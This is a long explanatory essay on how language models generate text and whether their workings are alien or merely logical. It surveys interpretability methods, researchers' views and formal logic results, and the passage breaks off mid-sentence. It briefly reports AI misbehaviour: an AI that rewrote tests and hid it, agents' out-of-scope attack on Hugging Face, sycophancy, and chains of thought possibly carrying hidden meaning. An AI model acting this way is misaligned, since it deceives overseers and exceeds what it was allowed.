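# Is the way language models produce text alien to human reasoning, or merely logical?

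## How a language model produces text, and how its workings are studied

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. In a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, it writes the replies. Researchers disagree about how to describe what happens inside it. Some hold that the process is foreign to human thought, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *An Alien Mind* (2026). Others see nothing strange in it, because they think the output follows from the mathematics, the training or ordinary inference.

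### One forward pass

The model works in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A small separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and these tokens need not match the letters a person sees. In *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic, one model's tokenizer turns "NDAG" into a marker for capitals, then "n", then "dag".

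Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, call the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* introduced this network design in 2017. The network looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The 2017 design had 512 numbers in each vector and six layers in the stack, and current models have many more layers. Each layer has two main parts.

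The first part, attention, moves information between positions in the text. A word's vector has to draw on its neighbours because the word's meaning or form can depend on them. The lecture slides *Transformers (II)* (O'Connor, 2025) give the examples of "bank", which can mean the side of a river or a financial institution, and "are", which must agree with "keys". Slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) lay out the calculation. The network measures how similar the current position's vector is to itself and to the vector of each earlier position, but never a later one, by taking their dot product, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. It divides each dot product by the square root of the number of entries in the vector, because very large values would impede training, and turns the results into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to mix information from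 those positions. In a full transformer, learned matrices first convert each vector into separate versions for comparing and for mixing.

The second part, a feed-forward network, works on each position separately. Each part adds its result to the vector it started from. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2024) therefore describe a stream at each position that every layer reads from and writes back to. The numbers in this stream, together with the other intermediate results, are the network's activations.

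After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function with the name softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the gaps between scores matter, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities. Every probability is also above zero, as the University of Oxford's slides *Transformers* (2025) note, so even an absurd continuation has a small chance. The forward pass ends with these probabilities, and no step in it involves a random draw.

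### Where chance enters

A separate rule picks the next token from the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the second token in the example would come up about one time in four. The University of Washington slides *Large Language Models* illustrate the risk of unrestricted sampling with a sentence about Paris that turns into "accordion Tuesday gravel". They also give two ways to exclude improbable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total, such as 0.9, which would drop the third token in the example.

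Developers can also adjust the spread with a setting, temperature (*T*). The program divides every score by *T* before it applies softmax, with these results for the three tokens (rounded):

| Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

As *T* approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, which is why engineers call greedy decoding "temperature 0". The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the next forward pass on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Heintz (2026) points out in lecture slides that one can equally view a language model as a device that assigns probabilities to pieces of text.

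Even at temperature 0, where the same prompt ought to give the same text every time, the text often varies. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on Qwen3-235B, a model with public weights. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the runs produced 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were the same in every run. From the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

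The differences start with rounding. Computers store these numbers to limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracts 10<sup>20</sup>, it returns 0, but if it subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> from itself and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which this kind of error changed a model's text. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, it gave them 46.64% and 46.65%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead of "know". The team tested twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size (the number of requests processed together). One small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied across these combinations with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.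 When the team used 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, the variation on that test disappeared.

Researchers disagree about why the order of addition changes. Yuan and colleagues point to parallel threads on the chip, whose execution order can vary. Thinking Machines disagrees, arguing that a normal forward pass contains no step whose result depends on which thread finishes first. It says the batch size changes with the load other users put on the server, and the batch size determines how the chip splits up its sums. The evidence for this is good, at least for the model tested. After the company's engineers rewrote the operations so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 texts came out identical. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) offers a correction for a related problem, divergence between number formats. The correction takes little computation but does not guarantee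 identical outputs.

The text a user sees thus depends on the weights (the numbers set by training), the input, the sampling rule, and the precision and order of the arithmetic. Even the random draws come from a generator that starts from a fixed number, the seed. Variation between runs makes experiments harder to repeat, but it is not evidence that anything else affects the text.

### Training and chain of thought

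Pretraining sets the model's weights, starting from random values. A training program runs forward passes on existing text and compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. With the three tokens above, the penalty is 0.41 if the first was correct and 2.41 if the third was. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Nobody enters a rule of grammar or a method of addition by hand. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) observe in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that people define the training objective explicitly and understand it well, but researchers have to discover afterwards what procedures the network acquired in training.

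A pretrained model will continue any text, and it may well continue a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer or a series of actions, a grader scores the result, and the training program changes the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The grader can be a person, an automatic check of a mathematical answer, or another model. Pachocki says that in current practice an AI usually grades conduct against a written specification or "constitution". Post-training doesn't change the form of the forward pass, but it means the weights are no longer shaped only by predicting existing text. An expectation based only on next-token prediction may therefore hold for a pretrained model but fail for the released one.

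Many recent models write a chain of thought, intermediate text that precedes the answer. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it allows only a limited number of sequential steps. Each token the model writes becomes input to later passes, which lets the model carry intermediate results forward. In the Persuasion interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, attributes this practice to reinforcement learning, in which writing down intermediate steps helped models solve more of their training puzzles. He adds that the text may switch between English, Chinese and other languages unless developers train for readability. Bau regards the chain of thought as one more output of the network. Whether it is faithful, meaning that it reports the factors that produced the answer, is a separate question.

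### Three levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that one can describe any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry them out.

Suppose a pocket calculator and a schoolchild both add 47 and 38 and get 85. If both get every such sum right, they match at the computational level. But their procedures differ if the calculator adds the digits from the right and carries the one, while the child uses a shortcut and works out 47 plus 40, minus 2. If the child instead uses the column method from school with pencil and paper, the procedures match too, although the calculator runs on transistors and the child uses neurons and a pencil. Whether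 the calculator adds as we do therefore depends on which level we compare.

Ku and colleagues apply the scheme to language models. The training objective belongs to the computational level. At the implementation level, anyone with the weights can list every multiplication. The procedure in between is much harder to establish, and much of the dispute over the word "alien" concerns it. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) considers it a trivial use of Marr's levels to call the forward pass the algorithm, because this doesn't specify what the vectors represent or what the steps accomplish. Millière and Buckner make a similar complaint about what they call the "Re-description Fallacy". A model does multiply matrices and predict tokens, but that description doesn't identify the mechanism that leads from a particular input to a particular output. Similarly, "her neurons fired"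 is true of the child whichever method she used.

The borders between levels are not sharp. Ku and colleagues list the study of circuits under implementation, while Millière and Buckner place it at the algorithmic level. A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable step.

### How researchers look inside

In Persuasion, Bau says that neuroscientists can need five years to look at a handful of neurons, whereas computer scientists can look at billions of signals in a network within minutes. The difficulty is interpreting those signals, which he divides into two questions about what information the network contains and what information it uses.

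Probes address the first question. Researchers run many sentences through a model, record the activations at some layer, and train a small classifier to predict a property from them, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the activations very likely carry information about that property, but the model may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare probing to reading the ripples from block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could work out the word, but the pond doesn't use that information. A probe can also pick up a different property that correlates with the intended one.

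To answer the second question, researchers need a causal intervention, in which they change an activation and observe the output. The simplest kind, ablation, switches a part off. Its results can be hard to interpret because one neuron often helps represent several unrelated things, so switching it off disrupts more than the one being studied. Activation patching is more selective. The researcher first runs the model on "The capital of France is", which yields "Paris", and saves the activations. She then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", which yields "Berlin". Finally, she runs the Germany prompt again, but replaces one component's activations with those saved from the France run. If the output changes to "Paris", that component carries information that helps determine the answer.

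Interventions can also build on probes. Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) used probes on BERT, an early language model, to find the directions in its activations that mark whether a word is inside a relative clause. They then flipped that signal and measured the effect on verb agreement. Such tests are much better evidence than a probe alone that a model uses a piece of information. They do not show what else the component does or whether the researcher has found the whole procedure. An artificial change can also push the network into a state it never reaches in ordinary use.

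Probes and most interventions require researchers to guess in advance which property to look for, but sparse autoencoders do not. They are designed to deal with superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so single neurons have a mixture of meanings. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a long list of features, which are patterns that each stand for some property. A penalty in training keeps most features at zero at any moment. Researchers then name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

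The rebuilding is imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues used a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the feed-forward parts of a model. Their largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, had 30 million features and still left a normalised error of about 22%. The naming also depends on people. If a network used a distinction that people have no word for, the corresponding feature might look like noise to the person reading the passages. Even when a feature is well named, researchers still need to intervene on it to show that it affects what the model does.

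An attribution graph links features into a step-by-step account of how a model produced one output. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through features for each word's first letter, and end at a feature that makes "DAG" more likely.

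Such a graph traces influences in a substitute for the original model, in which the researchers have replaced the feed-forward parts with transcoder features. On a varied set of prompts, the best substitute for an 18-layer model matched the original's top token half of the time. For any single prompt, the researchers can make the outputs match exactly by adding back the errors and freezing the attention weights at the values that the original model computed, but they warn that the mechanisms may still differ. Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. "National" has almost no influence in the acronym graph, and the researchers suspect that it acts through attention, where the method does not trace its influence.

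For these reasons, the researchers treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the original model. Suppressing a feature there affected later features roughly as the graphs predicted, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The substitute as a whole did less well when tested. When the researchers made the same changes to activations in the substitute and the original, the two responded fairly similarly one layer later, but the discrepancies compounded over the following layers. A prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and leaves Copenhagen's country to be filled in shows how a mismatch can arise. With a separate transcoder for each layer, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced one another in a long chain, while the cross-layer version collapsed the Copenhagen features into the first layer. If the original model does contain the chain, the simpler graph is wrong about how the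 model reaches "Denmark", even though it gives the right word.

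## What "alien" and "merely logical" mean, and who says so

"Alien" and "merely logical" each cover several claims. A language model is alien in origin if the process that produced it differs from the one that produced human minds. It is alien in procedure if it reaches an answer by steps that people do not use for the same task. It is alien in concepts if it relies on internal distinctions that people have no adequate concepts for.

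"Merely logical" is just as loose. It can mean that the output is lawful, meaning that the weights, the input and the sampling rule fully determine it. It can mean that the output is predictable from the model's training data and objective. Or it can mean that the model is inferential, reaching conclusions by steps that match valid rules of inference.

A traditional chess program shows that some of these claims can be true of a system when others are false. Programmers wrote it, so it is alien in origin. It examines millions of positions, far more than a grandmaster does, so it is alien in procedure too. But it scores those positions by counting pieces and checking the safety of the king, which any club player understands, so its concepts are not alien, and every move it makes is lawful.

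### Who calls language models alien

Pachocki's claim is about how AI is made. He says developers grow an AI more than they design it, by repeating a simple optimisation step many times with an enormous amount of computing power. The resulting system is too complex for anyone to describe fully, although researchers can pick out small mechanisms in it, as neuroscientists do in a brain. He says this intelligence is "not directly comparable" to the human kind, so a model can be very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it exceeds enough of them. He also says developers cannot assume that a model follows human principles by default, or extends them to new situations as a person would.

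One of his examples is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The agents followed a rule against social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), but they took other actions that were out of scope and went against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings.

This is a stronger argument for caution than for a difference between models and people. "Cannot assume" means that anyone who expects human-like conduct must provide evidence for it, but a different process can still produce a similar result, as when camera-like eyes evolved separately in octopuses and vertebrates. People can also follow a rule they learned by drill and miss its point in other situations. Pachocki does not claim that the steps or concepts inside a model are alien. He writes that it works through abstract concepts and can simulate parts of human behaviour.

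In the Italian press, Key4biz's *Capo scienziato di OpenAI avverte* objects that the title *An Alien Mind* is not neutral. It argues that Pachocki makes an industrial strategy of growth through ever more computing power look almost like a law of nature, which draws attention away from who chose to speed up and who pays for it. This criticism concerns the word's effect on public debate and has no bearing on whether training differs from the process that produced human minds.

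Nate Soares, who campaigns on the risks of AI, told Yascha Mounk in an interview for Persuasion that people should think of AIs more as "a strange alien organism" than as a traditional computer program. He cited users' reports of an AI that changed the tests for a problem instead of solving it, admitted the mistake, then did it again and hid what it had done. Because Soares is comparing models with software in which programmers write each rule, rather than with people, his remark could be right even if models turned out to think much as people do.

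The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy makes the fullest comparison with living things in *The space of minds*. Natural selection shaped animals to keep a body alive in a dangerous world. It gave them fear, anger and disgust, drives for status and reproduction, and a strong ability to work out what others think. Language models get most of their training signal from imitating human text. Reinforcement learning then adds what Karpathy calls an urge to guess the underlying task and collect its reward. Companies also select models by testing which version brings users back each day, and he says this pressure leads to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

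Karpathy uses the same comparison to explain why models' abilities are so uneven. An animal that fails at any one task may die, so evolution favours general ability, but nothing comparable happens to a model that cannot count the letter "r" in "strawberry". He calls language models humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, but adds that they are still rooted in animal intelligence because they learn from human writing. In an interview that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy says that developers are building "ghosts or spirits" because they train models by imitation, not evolution.

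Some parts of Karpathy's comparison are firmer than others. For the learning method, he writes stochastic gradient descent (repeated small changes to the weights) on the model's side and question marks on the animal's, so it is hard to say how far the two methods differ. He puts more weight on the difference in objectives, which is much easier to establish. His steps from objective to behaviour are plausible, but he does not test them. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues explain the strawberry failure by the tokenizer, since a model that receives "str", "aw" and "berry" does not receive the separate letters. They compare this to a limit of perception. Both explanations could be true, because stronger pressure to spell might have led a model to learn the letters in each token.

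A model's way of producing text could have a different origin from human reasoning and still follow the same steps. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, a 2023 forum post, argues that the steps are probably alien, since a system can predict something well without working like the thing it predicts. A person can work out in her head what a short Python program will print, but she doesn't translate it into machine instructions and execute them one by one, as a computer does. Similarly, a model might predict what people write without thinking as they do.

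The post also argues that human-looking mistakes are weak evidence of human-like thinking. Its author gave text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, transcripts of Python sessions, including one that a working interpreter could not have produced, and looked at the probabilities the model assigned to the next token. A person might have given similar probabilities in some cases, but in the author's view by very different means. A model and an inattentive person may make similar mistakes simply because they are about equally good at the task. That objection is fair, but it doesn't show that their procedures differ. The post also covers only single predictions, not chains of thought.

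In one of its thought experiments, aliens train a transformer on the text of their own internet. If the result worked more like our language models than like the aliens, then architecture and training method would affect how a model produces text more than whose text it learned from. Nobody can run the experiment, but anyone who argues that a model thinks like a human because it was trained on human text has to assume that the aliens' model would work more like the aliens.

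Bau comes closest to arguing that models use alien concepts, but he raises this only as a possibility. Persuasion wrote in the subtitle of his interview that the processes behind AI behaviour "may be fundamentally alien". In the published part of the conversation with Mounk, Bau himself makes a narrower suggestion, that a model might use words in its chain of thought that look like English but carry other information, or invent "layers of meaning that we don't comprehend".

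Some of the research Bau describes is evidence against a private code. His student Koyena Pal copied chains of thought from some models into others. The receiving models tended to follow the stronger models' reasoning and reach similar conclusions, and people found the more effective chains easier to interpret. Both results would have been less likely if the chains were written in a private code. However, Bau calls the study preliminary and says people may feel they understand a text without seeing what the model did.

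Bau's other example is translation from Spanish "gato" to Portuguese "gato", where a model could just copy the word. He looked inside the model with the logit lens, which converts vectors from the middle layers into token scores, as the model itself does at its final step. About halfway through, the lens gave English words such as "cat" and "feline", and sometimes the Chinese word for cat. Bau takes this as a sign of a concept that isn't tied to any one language. People have that concept too, so the example counts against a general claim that models' concepts are alien. It can't rule out exceptions, because the lens can only produce tokens from the vocabulary and would show even a distinction without a name as the nearest available words. It is a separate, philosophical question whether a mind could have content that people can't grasp at all.

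A popular internet image combines these claims. It shows a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, wearing a small smiley-face mask. The monster stands for the pretrained model and the mask for the friendly assistant that post-training creates. The image is a useful reminder that a pretrained model can continue almost any kind of text, and Karpathy likewise calls imitation the original behaviour to which developers add everything else. But the mask wrongly suggests that post-training adds a separate object, when it changes the weights of the same network that produces every answer. The monster also suggests a single creature with hidden purposes, and the ability to imitate many writers is not evidence of that. Finally, the model learned mostly from human writing, which is why Karpathy qualifies his own talk of first contact.

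### "It's just matrix multiplication"

On the other side, the claim that the output is lawful has good support. Thinking Machines obtained identical texts once batch size made no difference, as the claim predicts. It is hard to name anyone who holds this as a distinctive thesis, because researchers on both sides assume it in their work. Bau, for example, assumes it whenever he changes an activation and attributes the new output to that change, as does anyone else who does the same.

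The disagreement starts with the claim that language models are "just" multiplying matrices or "just" predicting the next token. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines arguments that this means they have no mental states. People use the same arguments to say that nothing strange is going on, though whether models have beliefs or understanding is a separate question from whether they are alien.

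In one version of the argument, the mental explanation is unnecessary. If a model outputs "I am in pain," the many descriptions of pain in its training text would explain the output, so nobody needs to suppose that it feels any. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that such an argument works only if the two explanations compete, so that accepting one means giving up the other, and the non-mental explanation is better.

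They accept that the explanations plausibly compete when a model reports conscious experience, but they see no competition in many other cases. Most people don't think that explaining a person's action by her neurons refutes an explanation by her beliefs. The appeal to training has a similar weakness, because "next-token prediction" describes many different tasks. If the text is "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", then predicting the next word is a logical task. The training objective doesn't prevent a model from learning logic from such examples, though the model may still fail to learn it.

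"It predicts the next token" is the simpler explanation, but it fits every output equally well, so it doesn't help predict what a model will get right or wrong. Suppose a model passes a test in which it must say where a character will look for an object that someone moved while she was away. If it passed because it can represent other people's beliefs, it should also pass different tests of the same ability.

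A defender could answer that the training explanation predicts that the model will fail when the story changes slightly. Grzankowski and colleagues respond that this prediction comes from an extra hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns. Next-token training is consistent with that hypothesis whether it is true or false. Their reply works against a bare appeal to next-token training, but not against a more detailed argument such as Karpathy's claim that selecting models for daily use makes them flatter people, because that claim could turn out to be false.

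The other version of the argument tries to exclude mental explanations altogether. Grzankowski and colleagues quote Bender, Gebru and colleagues, who wrote in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that a language model produces text without any intention to communicate, or any picture of the world or of what the reader is thinking. Their reason was that "the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Grzankowski and colleagues object that a system might learn to represent such things in order to predict text, or later, when developers train it on people's preferences. They also doubt that anyone yet knows what kinds of history a system needs in order to have a mind.

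That reply shows only that the question is open, but researchers have since looked for evidence. Bau describes work at Harvard by Yida Chen with Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, in which simple probes read a model's estimate of the user's age, gender and education from its activations with good accuracy. Bau and his colleagues also trained a model only on moves in the board game Othello and found that it represented the state of the board. These results make it hard to argue that text prediction never produces a model of the world or the reader. They do not show that the model intends to communicate or that it represents the reader's state of mind.

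Grzankowski and colleagues end with a limited positive view. On one philosophical account, a belief is an internal state with a certain content and the right causal role, and a model could have such a state without being conscious. They start from everyday opinion, citing studies by Scott and colleagues (2023) and Colombatto and Fleming (2024) in which many users ascribe some degree of mentality to these systems. Such studies don't establish whether the users are right, and Grzankowski and colleagues consider it plausible that all of them are mistaken. Believing that a model has a mind also leaves open whether that mind is alien.

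### "Merely statistical" is a different charge from "merely logical"

Critics who call a model a "stochastic parrot" mean that it strings words together according to how often they occur together, without regard to meaning. This is almost the opposite of following rules of inference. Suppose a prompt reads "All birds live under water. A sparrow is a bird. So a sparrow lives". A system that follows valid rules continues with "under water". A system that follows only the most common associations of "sparrow" might write "in a nest". Someone who dismisses a model as merely statistical and someone who dismisses it as merely logical therefore expect different answers to this prompt, and at most one of them can be right about how the model produced its answer.

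In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who is to operate on his son says, "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024, language models still gave this answer when the prompt said that the mother had died in the crash or stressed that the surgeon was a man. This looks like association rather than inference, but even a purely associative mistake need not be alien to human reasoning. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the models' mistake with the Moses illusion in people. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, without noticing that Noah built the Ark. Early or smaller language models often did the same.

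Researchers usually alter test questions to distinguish memorised patterns from a general method, but the results are hard to interpret. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders seldom know whether a question was in it. New questions help only if they differ enough from those in the training data, and Grzankowski and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how much is enough. Previous exposure and the wording of a task affect how well people do, too.

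Showing that models do more than make shallow statistical associations is not enough to show that they reason by inference, because a model might use neither rules nor shallow associations. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that next-token training leaves room for logical reasoning, but they do not claim that models generally reason by valid steps.

### The view that human text makes models human-like

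A third view is that models do have a different origin from people, but that little follows from this. People wrote most of the training text for other people to read, so the easiest way to predict it may be to acquire some of their concepts and methods. Bau says that training on this text builds a model of how human thought works, though he adds that human thought is only one part of the world.

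His best example is copying. People can repeat a poem by reproducing its sounds, which works for a short poem in a language they don't know, or by remembering what it meant and expressing that again, perhaps as a paraphrase. Researchers have found both routes in language models. Some attention heads (separate units within the attention part of a layer) copy tokens word for word, while others copy meaning. When the meaning heads copy computer code, they can produce a differently written program that does the same job, and when the surrounding page is in Japanese, they reproduce an Italian text in Japanese. Nobody designed the models to have the same two routes as people. But the similarity is broad, and the steps within each route could still be quite different from ours.

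A commenter on *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* listed more than a dozen studies comparing language models with brain activity as evidence that models treat meaning quite similarly to people. The post's author replied that the studies concern the parts of the brain that process language, and that similar structure doesn't guarantee similar function. The commenter's list also includes a paper that offers another explanation for why models fit brain data.

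Another commenter proposed that models do the same kind of thing as people making snap judgements, which would explain why their mistakes resemble those of someone who isn't concentrating. The commenter suggested testing this by training a person and a transformer on the same unfamiliar sequence to see whether they make the same errors. The post's author was not persuaded that errors could settle the matter without a study of the mechanisms. But a clear difference in errors would be quite strong evidence that the procedures differ. Shared errors would be weaker evidence that the procedures are the same, because different methods can lead to the same mistake.

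### Anthropocentric bias

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that comparisons of this kind can be unfair to models in two ways. They distinguish performance, which is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard, from competence, which is its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A knowledgeable student who panics in an exam has the competence but performs badly. Researchers readily allow for this gap in people, but Millière and Rathkopf think they seldom do so for models.

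Millière and Rathkopf use the name "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model's failure always shows a lack of competence. The failure may instead come from some other demand of the task. Hu and Frank (2024) tested grammar by asking models which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences, without asking the question. This comparison often showed better grammar, because the models didn't also have to judge the sentences.

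Unequal test conditions can have the same effect. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people did better than models on sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Lampinen (2023) put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

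A model may also have too little computation. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. They had it fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the ____ "were too big". The model ranked "jars" higher after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" higher after more, with no change to its weights. Finally, one mechanism can interfere with another. For example, a small network that has learned a general method for an arithmetic task can still give wrong answers while memorised answers interfere with that method.

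"Mechanistic chauvinism" is the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it succeeds by a method people do not use. Millière and Rathkopf would count a model as competent if it learned a general method of addition that differs from ours, because the method works for new numbers. They would not count a huge table of memorised sums, because it fails on any sum it doesn't contain. On this view, a procedure can be alien and still be a good way to add.

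Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start with human thought, but they treat human abilities as a guide to what to look for, not as a condition that every system must meet. One might argue that the human standard is the right one because human thought is the only clear example of thinking with language, and models learned from human text. But if the definition of an ability included facts about brains, no computer could have it, whatever any experiment found. They therefore recommend comparing people and models at the algorithmic level. They also warn about the opposite error, since a human-looking feature in a network may contribute little or nothing to its output.

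The argument counters the unfair inference that models are incompetent because they are different. It gives no reason to think that any particular model is competent, or that its procedures really are different. Evidence for either claim has to come from experiments.

### Which claims exclude each other

The table gives, for each sense, who holds it and what kind of finding would matter.

| Claim | Who holds it | Would count for it | Would count against it |
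|---|---|---|---|
| Alien in origin | Pachocki, Karpathy | Evidence that brains learn by methods unlike those used to train models | Evidence that brains learn by much the same methods |
| Alien in procedure | *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* | A circuit that reaches correct answers by steps people do not use for that task | Steps and errors that match those of people on the same task |
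| Alien in concepts | Bau, as a possibility | A feature that reliably affects the output but fits no human description | Human descriptions that predict when almost all features are active and what they do |
| Lawful | No particular advocate identified; a shared assumption | Identical outputs when weights, input, seed and arithmetic are the same | Different outputs under those conditions |
| Predictable from training | Karpathy, for some traits | A forecast from the data and objective that later tests confirm | Repeated surprises for people who know the data and objective |
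| Inferential | No advocate identified | Valid steps that still work when the premises are unfamiliar or false | Answers that follow familiar wording against the logic |

Lawfulness is compatible with every sense of "alien", because it requires only that something fix the output, however strange the process. Inference is also compatible with alien procedure. For example, a computer can check whether an argument built from 20 true-or-false statements is valid by going through all 2<sup>20</sup> (1,048,576) combinations and looking for one in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. That method is lawful and logically flawless, but no person would use it. An inference could also be valid while using concepts that people lack.

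Lawful output can also be unpredictable in practice. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company, and that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how models generalise. Karpathy is more hopeful and expects people who understand these systems well to be better at predicting their future features. Both agree that models are alien in origin, but they differ on how much one can work out from the training process before seeing the result.

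Some claims conflict, but only when they concern the same task and the same level of description. A model can't add two numbers both the way people do and some other way, unless it runs the two methods side by side. Nor can one step depend only on how often words occur together and also follow a rule that ignores word frequency. But Bau says models work with surface statistics in some layers and with meanings in others, so a critic and an admirer may each be right about a different part of the same network.

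## Theory: transformers as logical formulas, and predictions from the training objective

A transformer is logical in a literal sense if its whole computation can be written as a formula of logic. Theorists have proved that this is possible for several simplified kinds of transformer. They treat the network as a device that reads a string of symbols and outputs yes or no, which is easier to analyse than a chat assistant.

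### Formulas with "most"

First-order logic is the standard logic of "all" and "some". When logicians apply it to text, its variables stand for positions in the string. Chiang, Cholak and Pillay, in *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023), give the example of a formula that is true when every symbol is 0 or every symbol is 1:

$$\forall p\, Q_0(p)\ \lor\ \forall p\, Q_1(p)$$

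The sign ∀ means "for all", ∨ means "or", and *Q*<sub>0</sub>(*p*) means that position *p* holds a 0.

Plain first-order logic is too weak for a real transformer. According to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), it covers networks in which each attention head looks at a single position, but not the soft attention of actual models, which mixes information from many positions. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, therefore used a logic with an extra quantifier, M, for "majority". It is true when at least half of the positions meet a condition. "Most letters are a" becomes

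$$\mathsf{M}i.\ a(i)$$

The formula is true of "aab", where two of the three positions hold an a, but false of "abb", where only one does. A tie counts as true, so "ab" also satisfies the formula. To require strictly more than half, one can write ¬M*i*. ¬a(*i*), which is true unless at least half of the letters are something other than a.

A transformer can evaluate this formula in one layer. An attention head gives every position the same weight and averages a number that is 1 for each a and 0 for any other letter. The average is 0.67 for "aab" and 0.33 for "abb". The feed-forward part then tests whether the average is at least 0.5.

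Longer formulas can describe more interesting patterns. This one picks out strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's:

$$\mathsf{M}i.\,a(i)\ \land\ \mathsf{M}j.\,b(j)\ \land\ \neg\exists k,\ell.\,(a(k)\land b(\ell)\land \ell<k)$$

At least half of the letters must be a, at least half must be b, and no b may come before an a. The string "aabb" passes, "abbb" has too few a's, and "baab" has a b before an a.

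Merrill and Sabharwal proved that for every transformer of a certain kind, a single sentence in this logic gives the same answer as the network on every input, whatever its length. They first showed that a circuit of simple gates, which compare the number of active inputs with a threshold, can compute each component of the network. They then joined these circuits in the same pattern as the network's components. The joined circuit has a fixed depth however long the text is, because the number of layers is fixed. Barrington, Immerman and Straubing (1990) had already shown that such circuits and sentences with majority quantifiers can express the same things. The theorem also holds for a network that outputs a next token instead of a yes or no.

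The theorem assumes that the number of bits of precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length, so that doubling the text adds only a constant number of bits. Merrill and Sabharwal make this assumption because a head that attends equally to *n* positions gives each a weight of 1/*n*, which a fixed number of bits would round to zero once the text is long enough. Real chips use fixed precision, but by their calculation an ordinary 16-bit format can spread attention evenly over about 100 million tokens, far more than a model usually receives. The theorem shows that every such transformer can be expressed as a logical sentence, but Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many of the logic's sentences can't be implemented by any such transformer.

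### Formulas with "earlier"

Other theorists have found exact matches, in which every network has a formula and every formula has a network, by simplifying the transformer further. They use temporal logic, which deals with what happened before or after a given point. In the logic that Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, used, one formula is

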